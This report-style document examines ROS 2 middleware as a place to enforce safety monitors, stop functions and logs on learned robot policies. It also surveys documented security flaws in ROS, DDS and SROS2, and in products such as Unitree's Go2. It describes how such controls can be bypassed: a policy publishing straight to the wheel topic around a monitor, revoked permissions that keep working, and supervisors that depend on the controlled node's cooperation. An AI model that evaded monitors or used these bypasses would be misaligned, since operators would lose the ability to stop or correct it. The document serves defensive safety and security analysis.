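# Shared robot software as a place to enforce safety controls on learned robot policies

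## How shared robot software works and where a learned policy sits in it

Robot middleware is software that sits between a robot's programs and its operating system and network. It carries messages between the programs and schedules their work. The best-known example is the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source project that, despite its name, runs on top of an ordinary operating system such as Linux. *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls its second generation, ROS 2, the de facto standard for modern robot software.

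Developers now connect this software to learned policies, which are trained models whose outputs command the robot's motion. An engineer can fix a conventional controller's range of outputs and running time in advance. In *Harness Engineering for Physical AI*, Lee, Chae and Park (2026) observe that a learned policy has neither guarantee, because its output is sampled from a probability distribution and its computing time varies with the input. Robots of many makes share the same middleware, so a control placed there could cover many policies at once. The practical question is whether one of these shared layers could hold controls that a policy cannot avoid, such as safety monitors, stop functions and audit logs. It also matters how much those controls would reduce speed, how much effort they would require and what new weaknesses they would introduce.

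### Layers, from program to motor

From top to bottom, a robot that runs ROS 2 has these layers:

1. The application: the programs for perception, planning and control. A learned policy is one of them.
2. The client library: the functions that programmers call to send and receive messages, rclcpp in C++ and rclpy in Python. Both rest on a common library called rcl.
3. The middleware interface, rmw: a small set of functions that hides the messaging system beneath, so that developers can exchange one such system for another without rewriting their programs.
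4. The messaging system: by default an implementation of the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a publish-subscribe standard. The main alternative is Zenoh, a newer protocol whose designers had wireless and unreliable networks in mind.
5. The operating system: it runs the programs, shares out processor time and governs access to the network and to devices.
6. The motor controllers: electronics that turn a target speed or position into electric current.
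7. Safety-rated hardware: controllers and circuits certified to perform a safety function, such as cutting motor power, with a stated maximum failure rate.

Middleware covers the client library, rmw and the messaging system together. According to the ROS 2 documentation's *Internal ROS 2 interfaces* page, rmw contains only the minimum that ROS needs from a messaging system, while rcl holds the more complex functions that client libraries share. The default messaging system in the May 2026 release is Fast DDS, but the documentation's *Lyrical Luth* (2026) page lists two other DDS products and Zenoh at the same top level of support. A control written into Fast DDS would therefore have no effect on a robot that runs Zenoh. A control in rcl would cover both, but only for programs that use rcl, and a program can also use DDS directly.

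*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots with learned components, divides the robot into broader layers and adds one on top for the cloud services that send software updates, host models and collect data from a fleet. It describes the physical layer of sensors, actuators and power supply as the last line of defence against physical harm.

### Nodes, topics and the tools around them

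A node is one program in a ROS system, and a topic is a named channel that carries messages of one type. When a node publishes a message on a topic, every node that subscribes to the topic receives it. (ROS 2 also has services, for a request and a reply, and actions, for long tasks that the requesting node can cancel, such as driving to a goal.) Communication over topics is anonymous. According to the ROS 2 documentation's *Topics* page, a subscriber normally handles a message without regard to which node sent it. Developers can therefore replace a hand-written planner with a learned policy without changing the rest of the robot's software. For the same reason, a wheel controller accepts velocity messages from any node that can publish on its topic.

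Message recording also relies on this openness. The command "ros2 bag record" adds a subscriber to a topic and writes the messages it receives to a file. Because the recorder is only a subscriber, it cannot block messages from reaching other subscribers.

Nodes find one another through a process called discovery. According to the ROS 2 documentation's *Discovery* page, a node announces its presence when it starts and periodically afterwards, and it notifies other nodes when it goes offline. By default, DDS sends these announcements to the whole local network, while a typical Zenoh installation relays them through a router program.

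Quality-of-service settings govern how messages travel. Reliability determines whether the system resends lost messages, deadline sets the longest expected gap between messages, lifespan sets the age at which a message expires, and liveliness detects when a publisher is no longer active. Most of these settings only raise a signal, which is not enough to enforce a safety rule. When a publisher misses its deadline, ROS 2 generates an event, but nothing else happens unless a developer has written code to respond. Lifespan is an exception because the middleware silently drops expired messages, according to the ROS 2 documentation's *Quality of Service settings* page. Unless a developer sets a value, the middleware usually treats both deadline and lifespan as infinite.

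Nodes can also have a managed lifecycle, with four main states: unconfigured, inactive, active and finalized. In the design document for this feature, *Managed nodes*, Biggs and Foote (2015) assign the transitions to an outside supervisor, which can stop a node from processing anything by moving it from active to inactive. The supervisor could switch off a learned policy this way, but only if the node's own software carries out the transition. Biggs and Foote call a node that offers the interface but breaks the rules "malformed", but their design includes no way to prevent this.

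### From ROS 1 to ROS 2, and what SROS2 adds

ROS 1 developed as a research platform, popularised by the robotics incubator Willow Garage. It depended on a central name server, the master, which held the addresses that nodes needed to find one another. In *Robot Operating System 2*, Macenski, Foote and colleagues (2022) list three limits of ROS 1: the master was a single point of failure, delivery was unreliable over wireless and satellite links, and there was no built-in security. Developers tried to add security later, in a project named SROS, but found it difficult to maintain.

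ROS 2's developers started again, replacing the home-made protocol with DDS, which military, spacecraft and financial systems already used. They chose it over other messaging systems partly for its distributed discovery and its security standard. Nodes now find one another directly, without a master. This removes a weak point, but it also leaves no central program that handles all commands, where an engineer could install a single gate. The ROS 1 master would not have worked for this either, because it handled names and addresses while the messages went straight from node to node. A gate has to go into the software that every node loads, or in front of the motors.

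Security in ROS 2 is optional, and SROS2 is the set of features and tools for turning it on. SROS2 uses DDS Security, an extension of the DDS standard that defines five kinds of plug-in. According to *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration* (Fazzari, 2019), ROS 2 uses three of them. For authentication, each participant has a private key and a certificate signed by an authority that the other participants trust. Access control uses signed permission files that list the topics each participant may publish or subscribe to. The cryptographic plug-in encrypts and signs the traffic. ROS 2 does not use the other two, data tagging and security event logging, because the standard does not require DDS vendors to supply them.

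*SROS2* (Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues) includes a sample permission file for the TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot. The file lets the node that drives the wheels subscribe to the velocity topic, publish the robot's estimated movement and position, and do little else. A similar file could stop a learned policy from publishing on a given topic, but it would not limit the speed specified in a message the policy is allowed to send.

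The permissions also apply to processes rather than individual nodes. Each process needs its own set of security files, but developers can load several nodes into one process. Those nodes then share a single participant in the messaging system, according to the middleware survey by Lee and colleagues. A safety monitor running in the same process as the policy would therefore have the same permissions.

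All of this is off by default. The ROS 2 documentation's *ROS 2 Security* page describes one setting that enables security and another that makes it strict. Without the strict setting, a participant with faulty security files still starts but runs unprotected. Robots that run Zenoh need a further tool to convert SROS2 policies and keys into Zenoh's configuration. Researchers have also documented flaws in SROS2 and in DDS products.

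### What a learned policy puts out

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a learned policy that turns camera images and a language instruction into robot actions. Developers take a model pretrained on images and text from the web and train it further on robot data. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write such a policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ), a probability distribution over actions given an observation. The observation oₜ consists of the camera images at time t, the instruction, and the robot's readings of its own joints or wheels. Aₜ is a chunk of H future actions.

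Chunks help because a large model may compute only a few times a second, while the robot needs commands tens of times a second. Models for robot arms now usually predict chunks, though most navigation models still predict one step at a time. Either way, the robot acts on old information between outputs. At five outputs a second, a robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second moves 30 centimetres before the next output.

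Models differ in how directly they control the robot's motion. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026) covers outputs ranging from goals, paths and scores to action tokens and direct commands. If the model only proposes a goal, a conventional planner still works out the route and speed, and the planner's limits apply. A model that outputs velocities replaces the planner, so any checks inside the planner no longer run.

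### The path of one command

An operator might type an instruction telling a delivery robot with two driven wheels and a camera to go to the loading door. ROS already connects models to robots for tasks like this. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2026) uses it to link a navigation model to the sensors, motor control and obstacle avoidance of a car-like robot.

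The delivery robot's camera driver is a node that publishes each image on a topic, and the policy node subscribes to it. Permissions can restrict who publishes images, so that an outsider on the network cannot supply false ones. A separate monitor can subscribe to the same topic and compare the scene with the conditions under which developers tested the policy. The ROS 2 Release Team's *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth Released!* says the newest release also makes image delivery faster for large models by passing data between nodes without copying it out of the graphics processor's memory, for now only with Fast DDS.

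The model's calculation takes place inside one process, so there are no messages to inspect while it runs. A monitor can still measure how long the calculation takes, or read a confidence score if the developers have made the node publish one. A supervisor can deactivate the node through its lifecycle. The operating system can end the process even if the node doesn't cooperate.

The result is a message that contains a forward speed v and a turning rate ω. The node publishes it on a topic usually named /cmd_vel, and the publish call passes from the client library through rcl and rmw to DDS. On the way, ROS 2 ensures that each field has the right type, but a speed of 50 metres per second passes because it is a number. ROS 2 can hold a node's parameters (its configuration values) to a declared range, but the harness paper by Lee and colleagues finds no general mechanism on the publish path that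 compares a learned output with declared limits.

They propose to add one. A short file beside the robot's launch instructions would name the policy node and its topic and declare what the node may do. Their example allows a forward speed from 0 to 1.5 metres per second and a turning rate from −1 to 1 radians per second, assuming ROS's conventional units. It also sets a maximum message age, allows 8 milliseconds for each inference at 100 outputs a second, and names a fallback controller, which is simpler and verified and takes over when a check fails. These timing figures suit a small, fast policy better than the VLAs that Kadam and Parsa describe, which produce a few outputs a second. Other code in the policy node's process could also, in principle, bypass the check, because the libraries on the publish path run inside that same process.

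Developers currently write such checks by hand for each robot. They commonly place a monitor node between the policy and the wheels. The policy publishes on its own topic, the monitor examines each message, and only the monitor publishes on /cmd_vel. Because the wheel controller takes commands from any publisher on /cmd_vel, the policy can bypass the monitor unless access rules keep it from publishing there.

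Next the motion controller, also a node, converts v and ω into wheel speeds. If b is the distance between the wheels, the left wheel must run at v − ωb/2 and the right wheel at v + ωb/2. For v = 1.5, ω = 1 and b = 0.5 metres, that gives 1.25 and 1.75 metres per second. Both v and ω are within the limits of the example file, but the right wheel still runs faster than 1.5 metres per second, so wheel speeds need their own limit. The motion controller can cap them, and it can stop the robot when no fresh command arrives within a set time. It applies these rules to every command on the topic, whatever its source.

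The wheel speeds then usually leave ROS through a device driver, which sends them to the motor drive over a link such as CAN, a wiring standard from the car industry, or as timed electrical pulses. (Some robots extend ROS 2 to the microcontrollers with a smaller version called micro-ROS.) The drive regulates the current and can impose its own limits on speed and torque. ROS permissions and recordings do not cover the link between the driver and the drive, so a program with the operating system's permission to write to that link can turn the wheels without publishing any ROS messages. A safety-rated controller with its own connection to the motors' power supply can cut the power regardless of any software command.

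### The argument for the middleware, and its price

Almost every stage of this path could hold some control, but Lee and colleagues argue in the harness paper that the middleware offers breadth the other stages lack. (A harness, in their usage, is the software around a model that limits what the model may do.) A learned policy affects the robot's motion, the processor's schedule and network traffic all at once. The motion controller, the operating system and the network software can each regulate one of these more tightly than the middleware can, but only the middleware has some means of observing and controlling all three.

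Their example is a steering command that would have kept a vehicle stable had it arrived on time, but inference overran its time budget. A stability filter passes the command, and the scheduler records a late task. No component uses both results to reject the command, which is no longer safe when it arrives.

That gap is real, and the illustration is a fair case for combining the checks, but it is weaker evidence that the middleware is strong enough to be the only place for them. Lee and colleagues present a design but no finished system. They concede that events in layers the middleware does not observe can defeat a rule enforced in it, such as when a network interface reorders large messages. Some robots would also not benefit from checks in the middleware, because a verified controller already bounds the model's output or a person approves each plan before the robot moves.

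Enforcing limits in the middleware has several drawbacks. Someone must choose the limits for each robot and task, and the middleware would enforce a bad limit just as strictly as a good one. Any flaw in a gate that many robots share would also affect all of them. The check takes time too. At 1,000 commands per second, it has to finish within a fraction of a millisecond for every message, and Lee and colleagues leave it to a future prototype to measure whether it can do so without becoming a bottleneck.

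## Documented security weaknesses of robot middleware

A safety control in the middleware works only if outsiders cannot bypass it. For example, an outsider who can publish on the topic that drives the wheels can move the robot despite a monitor placed between the learned policy and the wheels. Security researchers have looked for such weaknesses in ROS since at least 2012, and later in DDS. They have found systems that require no credentials, programming errors in DDS products, design flaws in SROS2, and commercial robots whose makers left the message bus open.

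Reports of these flaws usually carry a number from the international catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and many also have a severity score from 0 to 10. A CVE entry records that somebody reported a flaw. It does not show that anyone has used the flaw against a working robot, and dozens of the entries for ROS probably describe flaws that do not exist.

### Robots that obey any sender

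ROS 1 does not check who is sending a message, and its master trusts every node that connects to it. *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues, 2018) explains that the designers of ROS left security out on purpose because they did not clearly understand the threats and were not security specialists. The lack of security does little harm on a closed laboratory network, but some laboratories had connected their robots to the public internet, sometimes without knowing it.

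To count the ROS masters reachable from the internet, DeMarinis and colleagues scanned all of the roughly 3.7 billion public addresses in IPv4, the older and still common form of internet address. They ran three scans between December 2017 and January 2018, spreading each over seven weekdays to limit network traffic. Because a command to an unknown robot could injure someone, they requested only descriptive information from each master, such as the names of its topics, and did not read any sensors or move anything.

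The scans found 144, 122 and 102 masters, in 28 countries. More than 70 per cent had addresses at universities or research institutes. Of the 144 in the first scan, 19 appeared to be physical robots with both sensors and moving parts, 37 ran simulations, and another 37 ran nothing except ROS itself. Most of the rest had only sensors or could not be classified. These counts are approximate because they are based only on topic names. The robots included TurtleBots, drones and a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot. DeMarinis and colleagues also found two of their own robots, a drone and a two-armed Baxter, which they had not meant to expose to the internet.

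They then used this exposure to read images from a US university research group's robot and move it over the internet, with the group's consent. They informed the owners of all the affected robots before publishing. A separate scan found 15 installations of Rosbridge, a program that connects ROS to web applications, including 11 on cloud providers' networks. Rosbridge has encryption and access controls, but they are optional and off by default, as they are in ROS 2.

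Chen, Der and colleagues repeated the scans between September and November 2023 in *Understanding the Internet-Wide Vulnerability Landscape for ROS-based Robotic Vehicles*. They found 194 ROS 1 systems on average, up nearly 60 per cent from 123 in the earlier scans. Most of the increase came from cleaning robots, which averaged 57 per scan and were absent from the earlier results. Without them, the three scans found 146, 131 and 135 systems. The share at research institutions fell from about 70 to about 35 per cent.

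Chen and colleagues also set up decoy systems running ROS 1 and ROS 2 on public cloud servers and recorded who contacted them. Some visitors were scanning specifically for ROS, but none of those appeared malicious. The decoys also received possibly malicious traffic that was not aimed at ROS. Together, the scans and decoys documented many open systems but no attacks on them. However, the decoys ran only a tutorial program that sends short text messages, so they would not have held the interest of someone looking for a robot to control.

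ROS 2 has no master to search for, but its DDS traffic can also end up on the internet. The security company Trend Micro found hundreds of addresses that answered DDS messages. DDS also runs in railways, spacecraft and medical scanners, so this is not a count of robots. Almost 63 per cent of the publicly reachable endpoints revealed at least one private address from inside their owner's network. They revealed 202 private addresses in all, which an intruder could use to map the networks. The company also found seven links to internal systems, each containing a keyword that identified a leading maker of telecommunications equipment.

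A software patch can't fix this kind of exposure, because the software is working as designed. The owner has to either block outside traffic at the edge of the network or turn on security features such as SROS2. DeMarinis and colleagues recommend blocking traffic because it is simpler than setting up authentication. Blocking would have hidden most of these systems, but it has no effect on programs already running on the robot, such as a learned policy.

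### Programming errors in DDS products

DDS lets developers define their own data types, so every DDS product has to parse messages in many formats as they arrive from the network. Programmers often make mistakes in parsing code. Trend Micro focused on this code and on the code that reads configuration files, and found nine vulnerabilities. These flaws let an attacker read or overwrite parts of a program's memory, in some cases including part of the value that determines which instruction the processor runs next. An attacker who controls that value may be able to take over the program.

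Who is at risk depends on which part of the middleware has the flaw. A flaw in the handling of network messages exposes any robot that an attacker's messages can reach. Trend Micro lists effects including impersonation, data collection and denial of service (stopping a system from working). A flaw in the handling of configuration files mainly endangers the developers and integrators who load those files while building a robot, and could let an attacker tamper with the software before any customer receives it.

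Denial of service is more serious on a robot than on a website because the lost messages might include a command to stop. A safety monitor that receives its data through the crashed program would also lose that data. Whether the robot then halts depends on its lower-level motor controllers.

Trend Micro also reviewed seven flaws that others had already published. Four had no CVE number, which makes it hard for an operator to find out whether a fix exists or has reached a particular robot. Another, CVE-2019-15135, affects every implementation of the DDS Security extension. The extension sends some information unencrypted, including internal addresses and the name and version of the DDS product. An operator who turned it on therefore gave eavesdroppers the details needed to look up known flaws in that version.

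Alias Robotics, a Spanish robot security company, announced 13 CVEs in DDS products. According to the trade publication Robotics 24/7, which covered the dispute that followed, the company claimed that more than 650 devices worldwide were vulnerable. Alias said it had seen the flaws in robots belonging to NASA, Huawei and Siemens, as well as in hospitals, banks and universities. Its co-founder Víctor Mayoral Vilches said hostile network traffic could make a robot unstable.

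Open Robotics, the nonprofit organisation behind ROS, replied that most or all of the issues had already been dealt with and that nobody had documented an attack using them. It went through the 13 CVEs by product:

| DDS product | CVEs | Open Robotics' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclone DDS | 2 | Patched |
| Fast DDS | 1 | Advice available on resisting floods of traffic |
| OpenDDS | 3 | ROS 2 does not support this product |
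| GurumDDS | 3 | Community support only, and few users |
| RTI Connext DDS | 4 | Proprietary, so the ROS community cannot fix it directly |

By this account, only three of the 13 flaws affected open-source products widely used with ROS 2, and one of those was in Fast DDS, the current default. Katherine Scott of Open Robotics added that the errors were in individual vendors' products, not in the core ROS libraries or the DDS standard. Mayoral Vilches disagreed about the fixes, saying that Alias could still exploit several flaws in the development version of ROS 2, either because nobody had addressed them or because the proposed fixes did not work.

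Both parties had an interest in the dispute, since Alias sells a security product for robots and Open Robotics was defending its own software. The product list shows that the figure of 13 overstates the danger to a typical ROS 2 robot, but not whether the patches worked. Scott's distinction also matters more to programmers than to a robot's owner, who receives ROS and a DDS product together and is affected by a flaw in either. For the four flaws in Connext, the owner had to wait for a company outside the ROS project to write a fix, and then for the robot's manufacturer to ship it.

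The nine flaws Trend Micro reported and the 13 Alias reported may overlap, because both investigations covered much the same small group of DDS products. Adding the two counts could therefore overstate the total.

### Withdrawn permissions that still work

SROS2 is a remedy for a system that accepts commands from any sender. *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, a 2022 conference paper by Deng, Xu and colleagues, tests whether SROS2 remains secure when it is set up correctly. In the paper's scenario, a group of robots works under a central control station. The owner runs a trusted certificate authority, all traffic is encrypted, and every permission file is correct. An attacker fully controls one of the robots and can use its certificate, but cannot forge another or break the encryption.

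A robot could be hostile because its supplier is, or because somebody installed a malicious package. Deng and colleagues point out that anyone can publish a ROS 2 package without a security check, and that cloud services connect robots from several companies to work on one job.

ROS 2 has more than 500,000 lines of code, too many to verify directly, so researchers built a smaller model of it. They mapped the functions involved in communication as a graph of 1,283 points and removed those that only handle errors, which left 89. From these they selected by hand 23 functions that determine how nodes exchange messages. They then described the behaviour of three kinds of process in a formal language: the owner who sets the permissions, the node, and the participant that represents the node in DDS.

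Next they wrote down six requirements, based on ROS 2's official description of the threats it should resist. One concerns the right to publish. Let pᵢⱼ equal 1 if the owner currently allows node i to publish on topic j, and 0 if not. Let qᵢⱼ be the permission that the node's participant in DDS is actually using. The requirement is

□ (pᵢⱼ = qᵢⱼ) for every node i and every topic j,

where □ means "at all times". A matching requirement covers the right to subscribe. A program called a model checker searched for any sequence of events that would break one of the six, and it found sequences that broke both of these.

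Deng and colleagues traced the failures to two separate flaws. The first is in how SROS2 replaces permission files. The owner signs each file, and SROS2 checks the signature before using the file. When the owner issues a new file with fewer permissions, the old file's signature remains valid, and SROS2 does not check whether a later file exists. A robot can therefore keep using a permission after the owner has taken it away.

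The second flaw is that a participant reads its permissions only when it starts. For a change to take effect, the robot must restart the node's publishing or subscribing. SROS2 leaves this restart to the robot, so the old permissions stay in force if the robot doesn't do it.

In both cases, the owner can cut back a machine's rights only if that machine cooperates, just as a supervisor depends on the cooperation of ROS 2's managed nodes. The timing flaw also affects robots that are not hostile. If an operator withdraws a learned policy's permission to publish on /cmd_vel after it starts driving erratically, the policy can keep commanding the wheels until its process ends. On a single robot, a supervisor with enough rights in the operating system can end that process, but the owner of a fleet has to rely on each robot's software to do so.

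The other two flaws leak information. SROS2's default configuration of DDS signs certain protocol messages without encrypting them, and these reveal which participants publish and subscribe to which topics. Other developers had reported this in two CVEs from 2019, and the ROS community had written patches, but at the time of the paper the maintainers had not merged them into the main version. The last flaw comes from how people write permission files. Several official examples list the topics and settings of other nodes in plain text, so each robot can read about its neighbours in its own file. Developers who copy these examples introduce the same leak, which they can avoid by listing only what each node needs.

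### What the tests showed, and what changed

Deng and colleagues tested the first three flaws in simulations that Open Robotics had built to demonstrate mixed teams of robots. In an airport terminal, a hostile cleaning robot kept its permissions for areas it had finished, including control of their automatic doors. It shut the doors on other robots, which then failed to complete their tasks. On a campus, a robot kept its permission to report positions on a topic that now belonged to another robot, and it reported a false position. The control station planned a route from there, and the other robot followed that route from its true position and ran into an obstacle. In a clinic, the leaked protocol messages let one robot log every other robot's location each minute and work out which was patrolling and which was making deliveries.

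The tests were repeated on three physical TurtleBot3 robots running a warehouse program from Amazon, with part of the system on a cloud server. False position reports again misled the control station. The targeted robot hit walls and other robots when its own obstacle avoidance was switched off. When obstacle avoidance was on, the robot stopped moving because the control station's commands conflicted with what its obstacle avoidance would allow. The control on the robot itself thus prevented collisions, but the attacker still kept the robot from working.

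These tests are good evidence that the flaws were real and could cause physical damage. They are weaker evidence of how common such damage would be, because the attacker started with complete control of one robot, the physical trial involved three small machines, and the model covered an example project with only two nodes and two topics. Deng and colleagues chose their method so that any violation it reported would be real, and they accept that it could miss others. For example, they noticed that the timing and packet sizes of encrypted traffic can still reveal which nodes are communicating. They examined the Eloquent, Foxy and Galactic versions of ROS 2, which has had several releases since.

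Open Robotics acknowledged the findings. To address the flaw in permission files, the maintainers added instructions to the development version's documentation on how to revoke certificates by hand. The paper's abstract describes the suggested mitigation as implemented, but the body reports only these instructions and adds that a complete, automatic solution did not yet exist. Operators who do not follow the manual procedure remain exposed to the flaw.

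Deng and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully patch the two permission flaws, because an owner cannot monitor every robot's configuration at all times over an unreliable network. They also think replacing DDS with another protocol would not help, since the problem lies in the design of SROS2. They propose having the receiving robots decide which messages to accept. The sender encrypts each message for a chosen set of recipients and signs it. Each recipient keeps a list from the owner of the senders it should trust and discards messages from anyone else. A robot that keeps an old permission gains nothing from it, because the other robots no longer accept its messages.

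They built this as a small Python add-on and repeated the three physical attacks, all of which failed. The scheme does not stop a robot from flooding the network with traffic. It also needs the owner's updated list to reach every recipient, so a robot out of radio contact would continue to trust a sender the owner has removed. This weakness is milder than the original one because recipients have no reason to ignore the update.

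### False messages with valid signatures

The false position reports on the simulated campus would have passed any DDS Security check, because the sender had a certificate from the owner's certificate authority and the owner had signed the permissions file that let it publish. DDS Security controls who can join the network and which topics they may use, but it cannot verify that a reported position is true. The control station was also receiving genuine reports from the other robot on the same topic, but it could not easily tell them apart from the false ones because ROS 2 messages do not identify their publisher. SROS2 kept no log that the owner could have used to trace the sender afterwards.

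Proper revocation would have stopped this robot, since its permission had expired. But revocation would not stop a robot from sending false reports on a topic it is currently allowed to use. The encryption scheme would not help either, because the sender would still be on every recipient's list.

Signatures also don't protect the sensors themselves, because DDS signs a message only after a driver program has created it from light or radio signals. If someone dazzles a camera, places a misleading sign in front of it or disturbs a GPS receiver, the driver passes on the result as usual, and the learned policy receives false information about the world in a correctly signed message.

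A learned policy can cause the same difficulty without an attacker. If it misinterprets a scene and publishes an unsafe speed, the command still comes from the right node, on the right topic, with a valid signature. To catch such a command, the robot has to compare it with something independent of the policy, such as a fixed speed limit or the distance to the nearest obstacle. The obstacle avoidance on the TurtleBots did this in a simple way. It reacted to what was around the robot, so the false position held by the control station did not affect it.

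### Products with an open message bus

Even when the middleware is sound, a manufacturer can leave its security switched off in the finished product. A recent case is the Go2, a four-legged robot from the Chinese company Unitree. Its software uses Cyclone DDS to carry messages, and one topic accepted programs for the robot to run. The robot did not check who sent them.

Anyone on the same local network as the robot could, without a password, install code that later ran with full administrative rights and remained after a restart. *CVE-2026-27509*, an entry from Croatia's national computer emergency team (CERT.hr), rates the flaw's severity at 8.0. Olivier Laflamme, who found the flaw with a researcher called Ruikai, published it on 26 February 2026. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes it and a second vulnerability in the same robot.

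An attacker who can run code with full administrative rights can do more than one who can only send velocity commands. A motion controller with a speed limit would still restrain a robot that receives false commands, but administrative rights let the attacker change the controller's software and any safety monitor or log on the same computer. Only controls on separate hardware, such as a circuit that cuts the motor current, would remain protected.

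The makers of Cyclone DDS could not have fixed the problem with a patch either, because their product was doing what Unitree had configured it to do. CERT.hr lists firmware versions 1.1.7 to 1.1.9 as affected, and version 1.1.11 only in the EDU edition, which suggests that Unitree had fixed the problem in the standard edition by then but not in EDU. A plausible reason for the difference is that people who buy an edition for teaching and research want to write their own programs for the robot, and an open message bus makes that easy. A manufacturer could still require a key from each developer, though this would be somewhat less convenient.

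Securing the bus would still leave other ways in. In October 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed a different class of flaw in Go2 versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4, in which outside input reaches the operating system as a command. It had a severity of 9.4, and OffSeq knew of no attacks that used it. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes weaknesses in other products that also had little to do with middleware: the Bluetooth setup of Unitree's G1 humanoid, the cloud permissions of Shark's robot vacuums, and an administration page without a login on Ghost Robotics' Vision 60.

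### Counting the flaws

Single cases cannot show how common such weaknesses are, and several groups have tried to collect them. Alias Robotics was early to start a public database. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues, 2019) presented it as a way to make manufacturers more willing to deal with reported flaws. Such collections depend on the quality of the reports in them, and reports for ROS have sometimes been poor.

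In April 2024, Mark Esler of Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, objected to a batch of CVE entries for ROS. He wrote in *83 bogus CVEs assigned to Robot Operating System (ROS)* (Esler, 2024) that the descriptions were vague and came with no evidence. One entry concerned a ROS version running on Python 3, although that version supports only Python 2. According to some entries, the ROS 2 developers would release a security update, but the developers said privately that nobody had contacted them and that the flaws were probably not real. The catalogue now marks the entries as disputed but has not necessarily removed them, so a simple count of ROS CVEs may include them.

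On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with links to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched an open database of published weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The first analysis, reported by Modern Robotics & A.I., uses data up to 16 November. Of the 1,134 records assessed, 897 describe flaws that an attacker could use over a network or from nearby, for example by Bluetooth, and only eight describe flaws that require someone to touch the hardware.

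The database has 255 records specific to robots. In 167 of them (65.5 per cent), an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network without logging in or needing any action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 (49.8 per cent), compared with 90 per cent for AI software. It judged that 81 could have serious effects on physical safety, but does not claim that anyone has demonstrated those effects.

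VicOne, a security company, helped to build the database. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the community's programme vendor-neutral, but the group's description on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions, names the researchers behind VicOne's LAB R7 as the organisers of its Robotic Hacking Village. Security companies benefit when robots look vulnerable, which is a reason to check the group's judgements about severity and physical danger. Those judgements are more open to interpretation than whether a patch exists.

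The percentages are also based on records rather than robots, so a flaw in a rare research machine counts as much as one in a popular vacuum cleaner. Including or excluding a batch of 83 disputed entries could change the results considerably, since they would make up almost a third of a set of 255. The figures do not separate middleware from wireless setup or cloud accounts, which Modern Robotics & A.I. describes as the usual weak points.

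The true share of flaws that have been fixed may be higher than the confirmed share, because a manufacturer can repair a flaw without announcing it. Even so, the gap of 40 percentage points between robots and AI software is large. Slow repair also occurs in other machinery. *Critical CODESYS Flaw Lets Hackers Take Over Industrial Controllers Without a Password* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a flaw in shared software for industrial controllers that affected 26 products, 13 of which had fixes available.

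## What the adoption of ROS and of its security features shows

A fix or safety control in shared software protects a robot only after someone installs it and turns it on. The developers of ROS replaced ROS 1 with ROS 2 and added security features that each user has to turn on. ROS 2 took years to spread widely. The security features seem to have spread much less, although nobody appears to have measured their use.

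### The move from ROS 1 to ROS 2

The first official ROS 2 release came out in December 2017 (Portugal, Rocha and Castilho, 2024, *Inquiring the robot operating system community on the state of adoption*). Almost five years later, ROS 1 still accounted for most downloads. The ROS project publishes download figures each year, using October as its benchmark month. Katherine Scott and Tully Foote compiled the download shares for 2021 to 2023 in the *2022 ROS Metrics Report* and the *2023 ROS Metrics Report*. Later shares come from the *2024 ROS Metrics Report* and the *2025 ROS Metrics Report*.

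| Year | ROS 2 share of ROS downloads in October | Companies known to use ROS |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 27.8% | |
| 2022 | 39.8% | more than 740 |
| 2023 | 57.9% | more than 910 |
| 2024 | about 72% | more than 1,250 |
| 2025 | 91.2% | 1,579 |

The company counts come from a private list that the project assembles from job advertisements, forum posts and other sources. The compilers think the list leaves out many companies.

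ROS 1 downloads have fallen more slowly than their share of all ROS downloads. Users downloaded 18.2 million ROS 1 packages in October 2023, 12.2 million in October 2024 and 11.6 million in October 2025. The ROS 2 share jumped in 2025 because ROS 2 downloads almost quadrupled. If they had stayed at their 2024 level, the share would have been about 73 per cent instead of 91.

Official support for ROS Noetic, the last version of ROS 1, ended on 31 May 2025. The project's management committee set the date by formal vote, according to the announcement *ROS Noetic End-of-Life*. Since then the project has provided no security updates, bug fixes or new binaries, as the ROS website had warned. Yet ROS 1 downloads fell by only 5 per cent in the year to October 2025, during which support ended, after falling by a third the year before. Some of the remaining users had other sources of help. Canonical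 offers continued security patches, according to its *ROS Noetic is EOL*, and the robot maker PAL Robotics did not limit its official support to ROS 2 until April 2026, according to its notice *Moving forward together*.

The project told users in its end-of-support announcement that 80 per cent of the community had already switched. That figure probably came from downloads, since the ROS website puts the share of downloads at almost 80 per cent for September 2024. The metrics report puts it at just under 72 per cent for the following month, so even the download share is uncertain by several points.

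These figures don't measure how many robots use ROS. ROS sends no usage data back to its developers, and the download counts leave out mirror sites, virtual machines and Docker, a popular system for packaging software with everything it needs to run. A manufacturer can download ROS once and copy it to thousands of robots, while an automated build system may download the same packages every night without running a robot. Such systems could explain part of the growth in 2025, when October downloads roughly tripled but the number of internet addresses behind them rose by only 56 per cent, to about 1.3 million. Some of the 11.6 million ROS 1 packages may also have gone to old build scripts that nobody has turned off.

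### Why users moved

Security does not seem to have been an important reason for the move to ROS 2. Castilho surveyed ROS users for a master's dissertation between March and June 2022 and received 103 valid responses. The reason ROS 2 adopters gave most often was that it was designed for production and backed by large companies. The next was its use of DDS. "It is secure by design" ranked eighth of ten reasons, ahead of only support for Windows and for macOS. Respondents also ranked security low among the features they wanted in robot middleware, although they recognised it as a weakness of ROS 1.

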